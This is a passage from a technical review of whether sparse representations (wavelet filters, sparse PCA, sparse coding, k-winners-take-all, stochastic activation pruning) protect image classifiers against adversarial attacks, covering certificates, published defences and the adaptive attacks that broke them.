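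The network's clean accuracy fell only slightly, from 99.31% to 98.97%. The linear classifier is well protected even against the informed attacker, which supports the basic argument. The network's accuracy under attack depends heavily on the attack used. *Combating Adversarial Attacks Using Sparse Representations* (Gopalakrishnan, Marzi and colleagues, 2018), a shorter paper from the same group, reported 84.04% accuracy for a similar network at the larger budget of 0.25, but that attack took only one step.

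The PGD test was adaptive. Selecting the K largest coefficients gives a poor gradient wherever the selection changes, so Gopalakrishnan and colleagues tried three replacements for that gradient. Accuracy was 64.62% when the attack treated the defence as if it passed the image through unchanged, 65.48% when it used the projection onto the patterns currently kept, and 61.04% when it repeatedly re-estimated which patterns the defence would keep. They report the lowest figure, which is an upper bound on accuracy against all three attacks combined, because an attacker who tried all three on every image would do at least as well.

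They also ran an attack that searches for the smallest L2 change, which reduced accuracy to 0.92%. About 94% of its images exceeded the L∞ limit of 0.2, so this doesn't contradict the PGD result. But it shows that almost every digit had an adversarial version once the attacker could change some pixels by more than 0.2.

The support condition held approximately for most images, but the overlap between the old and new supports was distributed almost identically for images that survived the attack and images that didn't. Changes in the support therefore don't explain which images failed.

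### Sparse weights at the entrance

*Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (Steunou, Druilhe and Saue, 2025) applies the same arithmetic to sparse weights. It compares ordinary and sparse principal component analysis (PCA) as the first stage of a classifier. PCA replaces an image's pixels with a smaller number of features, each a weighted sum of pixels, chosen to preserve as much of the variation between images as possible. Ordinary PCA usually gives every pixel some weight in every feature, while sparse PCA forces most of those weights to zero. All the features can still respond to every image, so the comparison tests sparse weights, and it is relevant to sparse activations only because the two share the same mathematics.

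Let W be the matrix of feature weights and u the weights of a linear classifier that uses the features. The score is u·Wx plus a constant, so the weight on each pixel is the corresponding entry of Wᵀu. If m is the margin, the distance of the clean score from zero on the correct side, the prediction is safe for every L∞ budget below

m / ‖Wᵀu‖₁

and for every L2 budget below m / ‖Wᵀu‖₂. These certificates are exact, because the sign attack reaches the L∞ limit and a change in the direction of Wᵀu reaches the L2 limit. With more than two classes, the same test applies to the winning class against each rival in turn.

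The case for sparsity is clearest with a single feature. In the paper's formulation, every feature's weight vector has length 1. If a feature has equal weights on all 784 MNIST pixels, their absolute values add up to 28. Steunou and colleagues kept about 5% of the weights, or 39 pixels, and equal weights on that many pixels add up to only about 6.2. An L∞ attacker can therefore move the sparse feature less than a quarter as far. The certificate may not grow in proportion, because sparsity can also reduce the margin.

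The paper claims that sparsity also enlarges the L2 certificate, but its argument doesn't establish this. The argument bounds ‖Wᵀu‖₂ by the length of u times the spectral norm of W, which is the largest factor by which W can multiply a vector's length. The features' weight vectors have length 1 in both ordinary and sparse PCA, so this norm is at least 1. In ordinary PCA the vectors are also at right angles to each other, which makes the norm exactly 1, so sparse PCA can't improve the bound.

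The guarantee is looser for a non-linear classifier. If the classifier after the projection has a Lipschitz constant of L, meaning it magnifies any change by at most L, the whole system magnifies a change by at most L times the corresponding norm of W. Steunou and colleagues bound the L∞ version of that norm by summing the lengths of every pixel's weight vector. The sum falls if the features rely on the same few pixels. But 100 features with 39 pixels each have 3,900 non-zero weights, or about five per pixel. If those weights are evenly distributed, the bound is as large as it is for dense features.

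In the experiments, a small network with hidden layers of 256 and 128 units classified images from 100 to 200 features. It was tested on MNIST and on telling aeroplanes from frogs in greyscale CIFAR-10 images, with 10,000 training images and 2,000 test images for the second task. Under a single gradient-sign step on MNIST with ε at 0.1, the network with sparse features stayed above 95% accuracy, while the one with ordinary PCA fell below 80%. At 0.2, the sparse network scored about 70% and the PCA network was close to chance. Steunou and colleagues found a larger gap under PGD with 40 steps, and the sparse version also did better on the aeroplanes and frogs. Its advantage was slight under Square Attack, which uses no gradients.

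A linear projection has a usable gradient, so gradient masking is an unlikely explanation. The comparison is narrow because it only sets one projection against another, with no adversarially trained network as a reference, and its L2 budgets stop at 0.2. The paper reports no certified accuracies, although it notes that a linear classifier would make them easy to compute. All its attack results come from the non-linear network, which the exact certificates don't cover.

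### A certificate for a learned sparse code

Wavelets are fixed in advance, and PCA takes no account of the classes. Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding*, proved a guarantee for a model that learns its own patterns together with the classifier. The patterns, called atoms, are the columns D₁ to Dₚ of a matrix D, the dictionary, and each has length 1. The encoder describes an image x by the code z that minimises

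½‖x − Dz‖₂² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is small when the atoms rebuild the image well, and the second is the L1 penalty. A linear classifier then takes the code as input. The number of active atoms can vary from image to image, unlike in the wavelet defence, which fixes it.

The residual is the difference between the image and its reconstruction, x − Dz. At the minimum, every active atom has a correlation of exactly λ, in absolute value, with the residual, and every inactive atom has a correlation of at most λ. An atom's slack, λ − |Dᵢ·(x − Dz)|, is therefore zero if the atom is active, and otherwise measures how far it is from becoming active. The encoder gap τₛ is the (s + 1)th smallest slack among all p atoms. A large gap means that at least p − s atoms are far from becoming active.

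For example, take five atoms at right angles to each other and λ = 0.2. Soft thresholding then gives the code.

| Atom | Correlation with the image | Code | Correlation with the residual | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |

The third smallest slack is 0.08, so τ₂ = 0.08. Similarly, τ₃ = 0.15 and τ₄ = 0.20. A larger s gives a larger gap because the proof then allows more atoms to become active.

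The theorem also needs the atoms to be fairly distinct. The number ηₛ measures how far the dictionary distorts codes with s active atoms: the squared length of Dz lies between 1 − ηₛ and 1 + ηₛ times that of z. Let ρ be the margin by which the correct class beats its nearest rival, and let c be the largest distance between the weight vectors of any two classes. No change of L2 length ν or less can alter the label if

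ν ≤ the smaller of τₛ/2 and ρ√(1 − ηₛ)/c

The proof follows the change from the image to the label:

1. The attacker changes the image by at most ν. Sulam and colleagues show that the reconstruction Dz then moves by at most ν as well.
2. The residual is the difference between the two, so it moves by at most 2ν. Since each atom has length 1, its correlation with the residual also changes by at most 2ν.
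3. If τₛ exceeds 2ν, at least p − s atoms can't reach λ and stay inactive. The codes before and after the attack therefore use atoms from the same set of s.
4. The two reconstructions differ by at most ν, and the dictionary can't shrink a code with s active atoms by more than the factor √(1 − ηₛ). The codes therefore differ by at most ν/√(1 − ηₛ).
5. The lead of the correct class over any rival changes by at most c times that amount. If the margin is larger, the label stays the same.

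In the example, suppose the score is the first activation minus the second. The margin is 0.3 and c is √2, so the condition on the margin allows a change of 0.21. With s = 4, the condition on the gap allows only 0.1, so the certificate is 0.1. The true limit is 0.21, about twice the certificate, because soft thresholding never magnifies a change when the atoms are at right angles.

Slack can't exceed λ, so the certified change can't exceed λ/2, however large the margin. A stronger penalty raises this limit but gives the classifier a cruder description of the image. Computing ηₛ exactly is generally intractable, so Sulam and colleagues replace it with an upper bound based on the correlations between atoms. They then pick the s that gives each image the largest certificate.

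They first tried the certificate on artificial data made from a dictionary of 120 atoms in 100 dimensions. PGD changed no labels within the certified budget, as the theorem requires, and the certificate was somewhat loose. They then trained a model with 256 atoms on MNIST, adding a penalty that pushed the atoms towards right angles to one another, and measured certified accuracy, which is the share of images both classified correctly and certified at a given budget.

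For comparison, Sulam and colleagues used randomised smoothing, which works with any classifier. It classifies many copies of an image with different random noise and takes the most common answer. If the majority is large enough, no small L2 change to the image can overturn it. They plot the certified accuracies of the two methods against the budget and call them comparable. The test covered only 200 images, so it can't reveal small differences. If a true certified accuracy is 50%, the measured figure has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points.

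The two certificates also have different drawbacks. Smoothing needs many runs of the classifier for each image and a separate smoothed model for each noise level, and its guarantee holds only with high probability (99.99% in this test). The sparse-coding certificate is deterministic and quick to compute once the encoder has found the code, but it applies only to this kind of model. Its ceiling was 0.1 with λ at 0.2, and 0.15 with λ at 0.3. Separate experiments are needed to test whether trained sparse-coding networks resist actual attacks on photographs.

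A second theorem concerns images the model hasn't seen. It limits the difference between the average worst-case loss on the training images and on new ones, provided the encoder gap exceeds 2ν. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the leading term is

b · √( (d + 1)p / m )

where b is the largest possible loss, d the number of pixels, p the number of atoms and m the number of training images. For 784 pixels, 256 atoms and the 60,000 training images of MNIST, this comes to about 1.8b, which is more than the largest possible loss. Bringing it down to 0.1b would take about 20 million images. The theorem shows which quantities matter, but at this scale it guarantees nothing. The certificate for individual images doesn't depend on it.

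### From one layer to a deep network

An earlier paper by Romano and colleagues, *Adversarial noise attacks of deep learning architectures*, analyses deep networks by treating their layers as approximations to a series of sparse encoders. Sulam and colleagues object that its guarantees assume a strict model of how the data arise, which real data seldom satisfy and which is hard to check in practice.

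Their own paper contains a condition of this type. If every image is a combination of at most k atoms plus a small error, a positive encoder gap follows for a suitable λ as long as

k < ⅓(1 + 1/M)

where M is the largest correlation between any two atoms. The artificial dictionary had an M of 0.054, which allows up to six atoms per image. If two atoms have a correlation of 0.5, the condition allows none. Measuring the encoder gap directly avoids this assumption, and Sulam and colleagues found positive gaps on CIFAR-10 images as well as on MNIST. They report certified accuracies only for MNIST and the artificial data.

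Even with a measured gap, correlated atoms increase ηₛ and shrink the certificate. Convolutional networks apply each pattern at every position, so a smooth pattern is closely correlated with its copy one pixel away. Sulam and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem's conditions may become too restrictive for convolutional dictionaries, the natural choice for photographs.

A related argument applies directly to ordinary ReLU layers. Suppose a network has one hidden layer, whose units have incoming weights wᵢ and outgoing weights vᵢ. An L∞ attack can change the total of unit i by at most ε‖wᵢ‖₁. If every inactive unit's total is further below zero than that, no inactive unit can switch on, and the score shifts by at most

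ε · Σ |vᵢ| ‖wᵢ‖₁, adding up the active units only

This gives a local Lipschitz constant, which limits magnification near one particular image. Without knowing which units are active, we would have to include them all in the sum. If all units have similar weights and 6.3% are active, the average Li and colleagues found in their image transformer, the local bound is about 16 times smaller than the bound for all units.

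The reduction depends on the inactive units being far enough below zero, which a count of active units doesn't measure. If they all sit just below zero, a small attack could switch on most of the layer's units, so a network could have very sparse activations and still have no protection.

Depth can make the condition much harder to meet. In an example convolutional network for CIFAR-10, each unit's weight vector has length 1 and its entries are equal in size. A first-layer unit that sees 3 by 3 pixels in three colours has 27 inputs, and an attack with the usual budget of 8/255 can change its total by up to 0.16. A second-layer unit might have 576 inputs, from a 3 by 3 patch of 64 channels. If all of them can change by 0.16, its total can change by up to 3.9, and in a third layer of the same kind the limit is 94. If only 5% of each unit's inputs in the second and third layers can change, those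 limits fall to 0.20 and 0.23.

In this example, sparsity greatly slows the growth of the bound but doesn't stop it. The smaller figures hold only if every inactive unit is at least 0.16 below zero in the first layer and at least 0.20 below zero in the second. These limits are pessimistic, because a single change to the image can't push every unit in its worst direction at once. A tighter proof would have to track how the units' responses depend on each other.

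Gopalakrishnan and colleagues treat each ReLU unit in a deep network as a switch. As long as no switch flips, the network is exactly linear in the image, and the K/N argument applies to its combined weights. When some flip, the shift has a second part that the linear theory doesn't cover. For random weights, they prove that a small enough step flips only a small fraction of the switches. However, PGD takes many steps, and their theorem doesn't limit the total number of flips. They suggest that random starting points help PGD by flipping many switches, which would fit PGD's success against their network.

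All these results assume that the signal survives. The K/N argument assumes that the discarded coefficients were zero, and the certificates depend on the margin the model already has. On MNIST, 3.5% of the wavelet coefficients were enough to keep clean accuracy near 99%, but handwritten digits are simple shapes on an empty background. On photographs, removing the brittle features described in *Evidence Sets* could shrink the margin as well as the attack. The theorems don't determine which would shrink more, so this has to be tested on photographs.

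## Do top-k and randomly pruned activations survive attacks designed for them?

The proofs either cover only single layers or need conditions that photographs may not meet, so the case for sparse activations inside deep networks depends on experiments. The best-known test cases are stochastic activation pruning, which switches off a random selection of units each time the network runs, and k-winners-take-all (k-WTA), which keeps only the k largest activations in each layer. Both original papers reported gains in robustness on CIFAR-10, but later attacks cut the accuracy of both defences to almost zero at the usual perturbation budget of 8/255.

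### Pruning activations at random

*Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* (Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) takes its idea from game theory. An attacker can prepare the best attack against a network that is always used, but is left unsure which network will classify the image if the defender picks one at random. The defence creates these random networks from a single trained network, with no further training.

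In each layer, it turns the activations into probabilities by dividing the size of each by the total:

pⱼ = |aⱼ| / Σₖ |aₖ|

It then draws r units with these probabilities, and the same unit can come up more than once. A unit survives if it comes up at least once, which has the probability

qⱼ = 1 − (1 − pⱼ)ʳ

The defence divides each activation it keeps by its qⱼ and sets the rest to zero. Dhillon and colleagues got the best results when r was about equal to the number of units in the layer. With r = 6, the rule gives these values for the six-unit layer used earlier to compare sparsity tools.

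| Activation | Chance in each draw | Chance of surviving | Output if it survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 52% | 99% | 2.53 |
| 0.3 | 6% | 32% | 0.93 |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | none |
| 1.2 | 25% | 82% | 1.46 |
| 0.7 | 15% | 61% | 1.14 |
| 0.1 | 2% | 12% | 0.84 |

Pruning makes the layer sparser, leaving an average of 2.9 of its five active units. But dividing the surviving activations by qⱼ keeps each unit's average output the same. The weakest unit, for example, outputs 0.84 in 12% of runs and zero in the rest, which averages out at its original 0.1. A soft threshold would have set it to zero in every run. In a purely linear network, the average output over many runs would be exactly the output of the unpruned network. Deep networks aren't linear, but Dhillon and colleagues found that pruned ones still behaved much like the originals, so they could skip retraining.

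They tested the defence on a 20-layer ResNet, mostly with a single gradient-sign step. The attack averaged the gradient over several random prunings. Each accuracy below for the pruned network is the unpruned network's accuracy plus or minus the gain or loss they reported.

| Budget, in pixel levels out of 255 | Unpruned network | Randomly pruned network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
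| 0 | 89.8% | 83.3% | 75.0% |
| 1 | 66.3% | 78.5% | 72.9% |
| 2 | 56.4% | 72.7% | 70.9% |

Pruning raised accuracy by 12.8 percentage points over the unpruned network for changes of 4 levels, but lowered it by 5.2 points for changes of 16 levels. The adversarially trained network was a weak baseline because only a fifth of its training images were attacked, with changes of 2 levels. Ordinary dropout, which gives every unit the same chance of being switched off, helped little.

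A single-step attack is a poor test of a randomly pruned network. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) soon tested the defence with a stronger attack, which took many steps and averaged the gradient over ten random prunings at each. It reported 9% accuracy at a budget of 0.015 (about 4 pixel levels) and 0% at 0.031 (about 8).

Those figures came from a faulty copy of the defence. Guneet Dhillon, first author of the original paper, and Nicholas Carlini, who wrote the copy, later corrected the record in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (2020). The original defence averages the network's outputs over many random prunings before it picks a class, but the copy omitted this step. To reach the published clean accuracy of about 83% without it, Carlini had to draw twice as many units per layer,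 so his network was also less sparse than the original.

When they restored the averaging, over 100 runs per image, the 2018 attack succeeded in fewer than half of its attempts to push an image into a chosen wrong class, even with more than 10,000 steps. Dhillon and Carlini then tested the pruned network on images made to fool the unpruned one, and 70% of them worked. An attack that ignores a defence shouldn't do better than one aimed at it, so the pruned network's gradients were evidently misleading. Their final attack ran each image through the pruned network but took its gradients from the unpruned one. It reduced accuracy to 0.1% at a budget of 0.031.

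This is roughly what we would expect from the averaging in the table. The pruned network gives nearly the same answers as the original, so it has nearly the same adversarial images. Almost none of the published gain remains at the standard budget. The published gains were largest at budgets of 1 to 4 levels, but the erratum gives no figures for those, so pruning may still help slightly against weak attackers.

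### Why hiding the gradient doesn't protect a network

Gradient masking was a known problem by 2017, and Athalye and colleagues showed how common it had become. They examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven depended on masked gradients. Some of these defences contained a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding. Others were random, or ran such a long chain of computation that the gradient shrank to nothing or grew out of control. The researchers completely broke six of the seven and partly broke the other, although the complete break of random pruning came only in the erratum.

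Masking the gradient fails because an attacker needs only a rough idea of which way to move each pixel. Suppose the true slope for every pixel has a size of 0.1, and estimating it from one random run of the network gives an error of typical size 1. A single run then gives the right direction for about 54% of the pixels. The wrong moves nearly cancel the right ones, so an L∞ attack achieves only 8% of its full effect on a linear score. Averaging 100 runs cuts the typical error to 0.1, which raises the share of pixels moved in the right direction to 84% and the attack's effect to 68% of its full size.

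A defender could add more randomness, but the network still has to classify clean images reliably. Its output therefore has to depend on something that is stable from run to run, and averaging over runs tends to recover it. Averaging ten runs per step wasn't enough against the correct version of random pruning. Using the unpruned network to guide the attack worked better, because the stable part is already visible there without averaging.

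Averaging also works on a deterministic network whose output has sudden jumps. Suppose a class score rises by 0.5 as the image changes, and the network rounds its scores to the nearest hundredth. The score then climbs in about 50 flat steps. The gradient is zero on each step, but comparing the scores at two distant points reveals the rise. If the jumps go up and down irregularly, averaging the differences between many pairs of points cancels them out and leaves the trend.

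### Keeping the k largest activations

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, masked the gradient on purpose. They cite research suggesting that accurate networks will always have adversarial images, and ask whether a network could at least make them hard to find. Their only change is to replace every ReLU with the function

φₖ(y)ⱼ = yⱼ if yⱼ is among the k largest values of y, and 0 otherwise

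Since layers differ in size, they set k to γN, rounded down, where N is the number of outputs in the layer and γ is the sparsity ratio. A convolutional layer with 64 channels at 32 by 32 positions has 65,536 outputs, so a ratio of 0.1 keeps 6,553 of them, chosen from all positions and channels together. Networks with ratios of 0.2 or less learned slowly, so the researchers started from a larger ratio and lowered it in small steps, making two passes through the training data after each step.

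Xiao and colleagues intended top-k to make the network's output jump when two units swap ranks. Suppose two units have activations of 1.01 and 1.00 and outgoing weights of +2 and −2, and top-k keeps only the larger activation. The score is 2.02. If an attacker lowers the first activation by 0.02, top-k keeps the second unit instead and the score becomes −2.00. From the gradient just before the swap, the attacker would have expected a fall of only 0.04. Keeping a smaller fraction of units makes the jumps bigger, because the units near the cut-off are then more active. In a deep network, a swap in one layer also changes the inputs to the next and can cause more swaps there.

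They support the design with a theorem about a single layer whose weights are random. It takes an image with m values and a changed version of it. If scaling up the image makes no difference, as with top-k, then only the part of the change at right angles to the image counts. Let β be the smallest squared length of that part to be covered, relative to the squared length of the image. The set of winners changes, with a probability of at least 1 − 2⁻ᵐ, once the layer's width is at least of the order of

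(m/(γβ)) · log(m/(γβ))

Wider layers therefore have jumps closer to every image, but the formula requires enormous widths. For a CIFAR-10 image with typical pixel values of 0.5, a change of 8/255 in every value gives a β of about 0.004. With γ at 0.1, the formula gives a width of more than 100 million units, compared with the 65,536 outputs of the layer above. The theorem leaves out a constant factor, so this is only a rough guide. Experiments provide better evidence for dense jumps.

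Training still works because it adjusts the weights rather than the image. In a very wide layer, different training images have almost entirely different winners, so a small change to the weights alters the winners for only a few images at a time, and the total loss over all the images stays fairly smooth.

Xiao and colleagues tested 18-layer ResNets with PGD, three other gradient-based attacks and a black-box attack that used images made to fool a different network. In each case they reported the lowest accuracy under any of the attacks. By this measure, k-WTA beat ReLU under ordinary training and under three kinds of adversarial training, on both CIFAR-10 and photographs of house numbers. In most cases, k-WTA lowered clean accuracy by a few points.

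### What averaging did to k-WTA

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-tested k-WTA and twelve other defences from leading conferences. Their inventors had already tested nearly all of them against adaptive attacks, but all thirteen lost much of their claimed accuracy in the re-test. The successful attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers.

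They doubted the original evaluation of k-WTA for several reasons. The attacks ran for only 20 to 40 steps and without random restarts, which often lower accuracy by ten points or more. Two of the attacks looked for small L2 changes, although the budget was set in L∞. No black-box attack queried the network itself. Adversarial images made for another network were a weak substitute, because such transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time and so can't disprove a claimed accuracy below about 50%.

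Tramèr and colleagues first extended PGD to 400 steps. The loss went up and down wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial images by luck. They then plotted the network's scores as they moved away from an image in a random direction. Even when the image had changed by less than 0.1%, the scores jumped from one level to another, stayed flat, and jumped again. A gradient describes only the level the image is on, so they estimated the average slope over a wider area, using 20,000 random changes to the image at each of 100 steps.

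The table lists the claims beside their results. All figures are for CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of about 8/255, with a sparsity ratio of 0.1 for k-WTA.

| Training | Activation function | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy claimed by Xiao and colleagues | Robust accuracy measured by Tramèr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ReLU | 92.9% | 0.0% | not tested |
| Ordinary | k-WTA | 89.3% | 13.1% | 0% |
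| Adversarial | ReLU | 83.5% | 43.6% | not tested |
| Adversarial | k-WTA | 78.9% | 50.7% | 0.16% |

Xiao and colleagues had expected their network to resist such approximations. They argued that an attacker would need a smooth approximation of k-WTA in every layer, and that the errors would build up from layer to layer. The averaging attack avoids this problem because it treats the network as a whole and doesn't need to approximate k-WTA in any layer.

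The attack needs about two million evaluations of the network per image. Athalye and colleagues don't count this kind of slowness as protection, arguing that a network that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second.

Attacks also succeed without access to the network's weights. In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020) gave the attacker between 1% and 100% of the training images and let it show images to the network and see the class the network chose. The attacker used these answers to train a substitute network, attacked the substitute with six standard methods and tried the resulting images on the real network. The jumps in k-WTA don't protect against this, because the gradients come from the substitute.

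In almost all these tests, on CIFAR-10 and on small grey pictures of clothing, k-WTA did about as well as an undefended network or slightly worse. Mahmood and colleagues attributed the slightly worse results on CIFAR-10 to lower clean accuracy, which came from differences between two software packages. They left out adversarial training to measure each defence on its own. By contrast, in the transfer test by Xiao and colleagues, k-WTA kept 62.6% accuracy after ordinary training and ReLU only 18.9%. The attacker in that test couldn't query the defended network to make a closer copy of it.

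### How a defence can weaken adversarial training

The 0.16% is the most surprising figure in the table, because adversarial training with ReLU gave 43.6% on the same type of network. Adding k-WTA seems to have destroyed the protection that adversarial training provided. The ReLU figure comes from the original, weaker tests, but Athalye and colleagues had found adversarial training hard to break. Their attacks left a different adversarially trained network with 47% accuracy at the same budget.

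Adversarial training can only teach a network to resist the attacks used in training. If jumps disrupt PGD's search during training, PGD returns images far from the worst within the budget, and the network learns to classify those. Robust accuracy then looks high under the same kind of PGD, but a better attack finds images unlike any the network was trained on.

A defence called thermometer encoding had the same problem two years earlier. It replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Its inventors combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy at a budget of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues reduced that to 30%, well below the 47% for adversarial training alone. They blamed the attack used during training, which was too weak to prepare the network for theirs.

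The natural remedy is to train against the strong attack, which Tramèr and colleagues recommend in general. This would be impractical for k-WTA because the attack needs two million evaluations per image. It also might not work, because they suspect that the jumps in k-WTA can create adversarial images that a smooth network would have classified correctly and confidently.

### A sparse filter that met the same fate

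In 2018, Bafna and colleagues published a defence based on a sparse Fourier transform, which filters the image before it reaches the network. Like the wavelet defence of Marzi and colleagues, it keeps only the largest coefficients, but it uses the discrete cosine transform and a network trained on the filtered images. Bafna and colleagues designed it for an attacker with an L0 budget, who can change only a limited number of pixels but can change each one by any amount.

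The filter's inventors claimed more than 75% accuracy on MNIST digits when the attacker could change 55 pixels. Tramèr and colleagues found this implausible because earlier research had shown that changing 25 pixels can be enough to make people read a different digit. The original tests had also used images made to fool a network without the filter. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked the filter and the network together, the typical successful attack changed 14.8 pixels, compared with 15 for an undefended network.

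This failure occurred without gradient masking, since every part of the filter had a usable gradient. The inventors had simply never attacked the complete system, unlike Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, who did so with their wavelet filter.

### Did sparsity fail, or only these designs?

The way these defences use sparsity has little to do with the theory. The guarantees for sparse codes hold only if the support stays the same, or nearly the same, when an attacker changes the image. k-WTA is built so that almost any small change to the image alters the support. Random pruning alters it from one run to the next even when the image hasn't changed, and on average it leaves every activation at its original value. Neither design filters out a disturbance in the sense the commenter in the 2021 exchange meant.

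The results still count against the simpler claim that having few active units is enough to make a network robust. With a sparsity ratio of 0.1, every k-WTA layer sets nine in ten of its outputs to zero. A disturbance also can't bypass these layers as it can in a transformer, because a standard ResNet applies the activation function after each shortcut rejoins the main path. Even so, k-WTA's accuracy under attack was 0%.

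However, a score of 0% can hide a small benefit. ReLU networks without adversarial training also score 0% at 8/255, so a sparse network that needed, say, 20% larger changes to fool it would get the same score. Measuring accuracy at a range of smaller budgets would reveal such a gain. The black-box tests were less severe, so a modest benefit was more likely to show up in them, but none did. Together, these results make a large benefit from top-k alone very unlikely. They provide little evidence about networks trained to keep their inactive units well below the point where they would switch on, a margin that the encoder gap measures.

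### What a new claim would have to show

Athalye and colleagues list several warning signs of masked gradients. They don't catch every case, but each is a reason to distrust a reported accuracy:

- An attack with one step does better than an attack with many.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks, as when images made for the unpruned network beat the attack on the pruned one.
- Some images survive even when the attacker may change them without limit.
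- Trying 100,000 or more random changes turns up adversarial images that the gradient-based attack missed.
- A much larger budget hardly raises the attacker's success.

Besides passing these checks, a researcher has to attack the complete defence, run the attack until more steps stop helping, and try at least one attack that doesn't use gradients. An image should count as robust only if it survives every attack. If one attack fools half of the images and another fools the other half, the lower of the two accuracies is 50%, but an attacker who tries both reduces accuracy to zero. Tramèr and colleagues also warn that no fixed set of attacks can replace trying to work out why a particular defence might fail.

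Re-tests of defences need checking too. The error in the re-test of random pruning went uncorrected for two years, and Dhillon and Carlini say they could find it only because both papers had released their code. The re-test's copy of the defence needed a different setting from the original to reach the same clean accuracy, and they think this alone should have raised suspicion.

Stochastic local winner-takes-all networks, a related design, have not yet been broken, mainly because they have had less scrutiny. Panousis and colleagues presented them at the AISTATS conference in 2021. These networks divide each layer into small blocks of units. In each block, the network picks one unit at random to pass on its output, with better odds for stronger units, and sets the others to zero. Panousis and colleagues reported gains under PGD and other standard attacks.

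Neither Tramèr and colleagues nor Mahmood and colleagues tested this design, and no independent re-test seems to have appeared since. Its random outputs also make it ineligible for RobustBench. Xiao and colleagues did test an older version without the randomness, and found it less robust than their own k-WTA. The newer version combines random selection with abrupt changes in which activations are kept, the two features that hid the gradients in the defences that were broken. Its reported gains are weak evidence for sparsity as a defence until someone attacks it with gradients averaged over both the random selection and the abrupt changes, and with a substitute network trained on its outputs.

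## Do networks built on sparse coding resist attacks better?

k-winners-take-all keeps the largest activations in a layer, even when several of them respond to the same edge. Sparse coding selects the active units jointly, so that a few of them account for the whole image, and it is the form of sparsity that the encoder gap certificate covers. That makes it a fairer test of the claim that sparsity filters out an attack. Sparse coding layers have mostly done better than ordinary layers against noise and weak attacks. Much of the advantage tends to disappear when the attack is fitted to the layer, and one of the most thoroughly attacked designs finished slightly behind adversarial training on CIFAR-10.

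### How units compete to explain an image

A convolution followed by ReLU computes each unit's output in one step, independently of the other units' outputs. A sparse coding layer instead has to solve a minimisation problem for each image. This problem, which also underlies the certificate of Sulam and colleagues, balances accurate reconstruction from the layer's atoms against an L1 penalty of strength λ. If two atoms overlap and one already accounts for part of the image, activating the other would add to the penalty but hardly improve the reconstruction. Units that would represent the same part of the image therefore suppress each other.

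The locally competitive algorithm (LCA), which Rozell and colleagues published in 2008, finds the code through this suppression. Each unit k has an internal state uₖ and an output aₖ. The output is uₖ − λ if the state exceeds λ, and zero otherwise. One iteration changes the state by

h · ( bₖ − Σₙ Gₖₙaₙ − uₖ ), adding up all the other units n

Here bₖ measures how well atom k matches the image, Gₖₙ is the overlap between atoms k and n, and h is the step size. An active unit lowers the states of other units in proportion to the overlap between their atoms.

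Suppose two atoms of length 1 have an overlap of 0.6, the image is identical to atom 1, λ = 0.2 and h = 0.5. The matches are then b₁ = 1 and b₂ = 0.6. Both states start at zero, so neither unit inhibits the other in the first iteration. The states rise to 0.5 and 0.3, which gives outputs of 0.3 and 0.1. In the second iteration, unit 2 reduces unit 1's input by 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, while unit 1 reduces unit 2's by 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. Each state then moves halfway towards its reduced input, unit 1 from 0.5 towards 0.94 and unit 2 from 0.3 towards 0.42.

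| Iteration | State of unit 1 | State of unit 2 | Output of unit 1 | Output of unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.87 | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| 7 | 0.97 | 0.18 | 0.77 | 0 |
| Final | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.80 | 0 |

Unit 1 stays active, but unit 2's output falls to zero at the seventh iteration. A ReLU layer with the same atoms and a constant of −0.2 would output 0.8 and 0.4, so both units would stay active. The next table compares the two layers' final outputs after a slight change to the image.

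| Change to the image | Sparse coding layer | ReLU layer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80, 0 | 0.80, 0.40 |
| 0.05 towards atom 2, at right angles to atom 1 | 0.80, 0 | 0.80, 0.44 |
| 0.2 in the same direction | 0.725, 0.125 | 0.80, 0.56 |
| 0.05 along atom 1 | 0.85, 0 | 0.85, 0.43 |

The sparse coding layer removes the small sideways change because unit 2's state rises only from 0.12 to 0.16, which isn't enough to switch it on. Once the change exceeds 0.1, unit 2 switches on and the layer becomes more sensitive than the ReLU layer. Every further 0.1 adds 0.125 to unit 2's output, compared with 0.08 in the ReLU layer. The sparse coding layer doesn't filter changes along atom 1.

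As long as the same units stay active, the sparse code is a linear function of the image, so an attacker can compute its gradient by backpropagating through all the iterations that produce the code. An attack computed on a different network, or one that treats the sparse coding layer as if it passed the image through unchanged, can miss the directions in which the layer is sensitive.

### Why an attack on LCA looks more like the target

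*Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks* (Paiton, Frye and colleagues, 2020) examines how competition changes the direction of an attack. It looks at each unit's iso-response surface, the set of images that produce the same response in that unit. For a single layer of ReLU units, this surface is flat, because changing an image at right angles to a unit's weights doesn't change the unit's output. A gradient-based attack always moves at right angles to the surface, so an attack on a ReLU unit adds a multiple of that unit's weights to the image.

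In an LCA layer, the surface curves because the output also depends on the competitors. In the example with the sideways change of 0.2, both units are active, and the gradient of unit 1's output is

(atom 1 − 0.6 × atom 2) / 0.64

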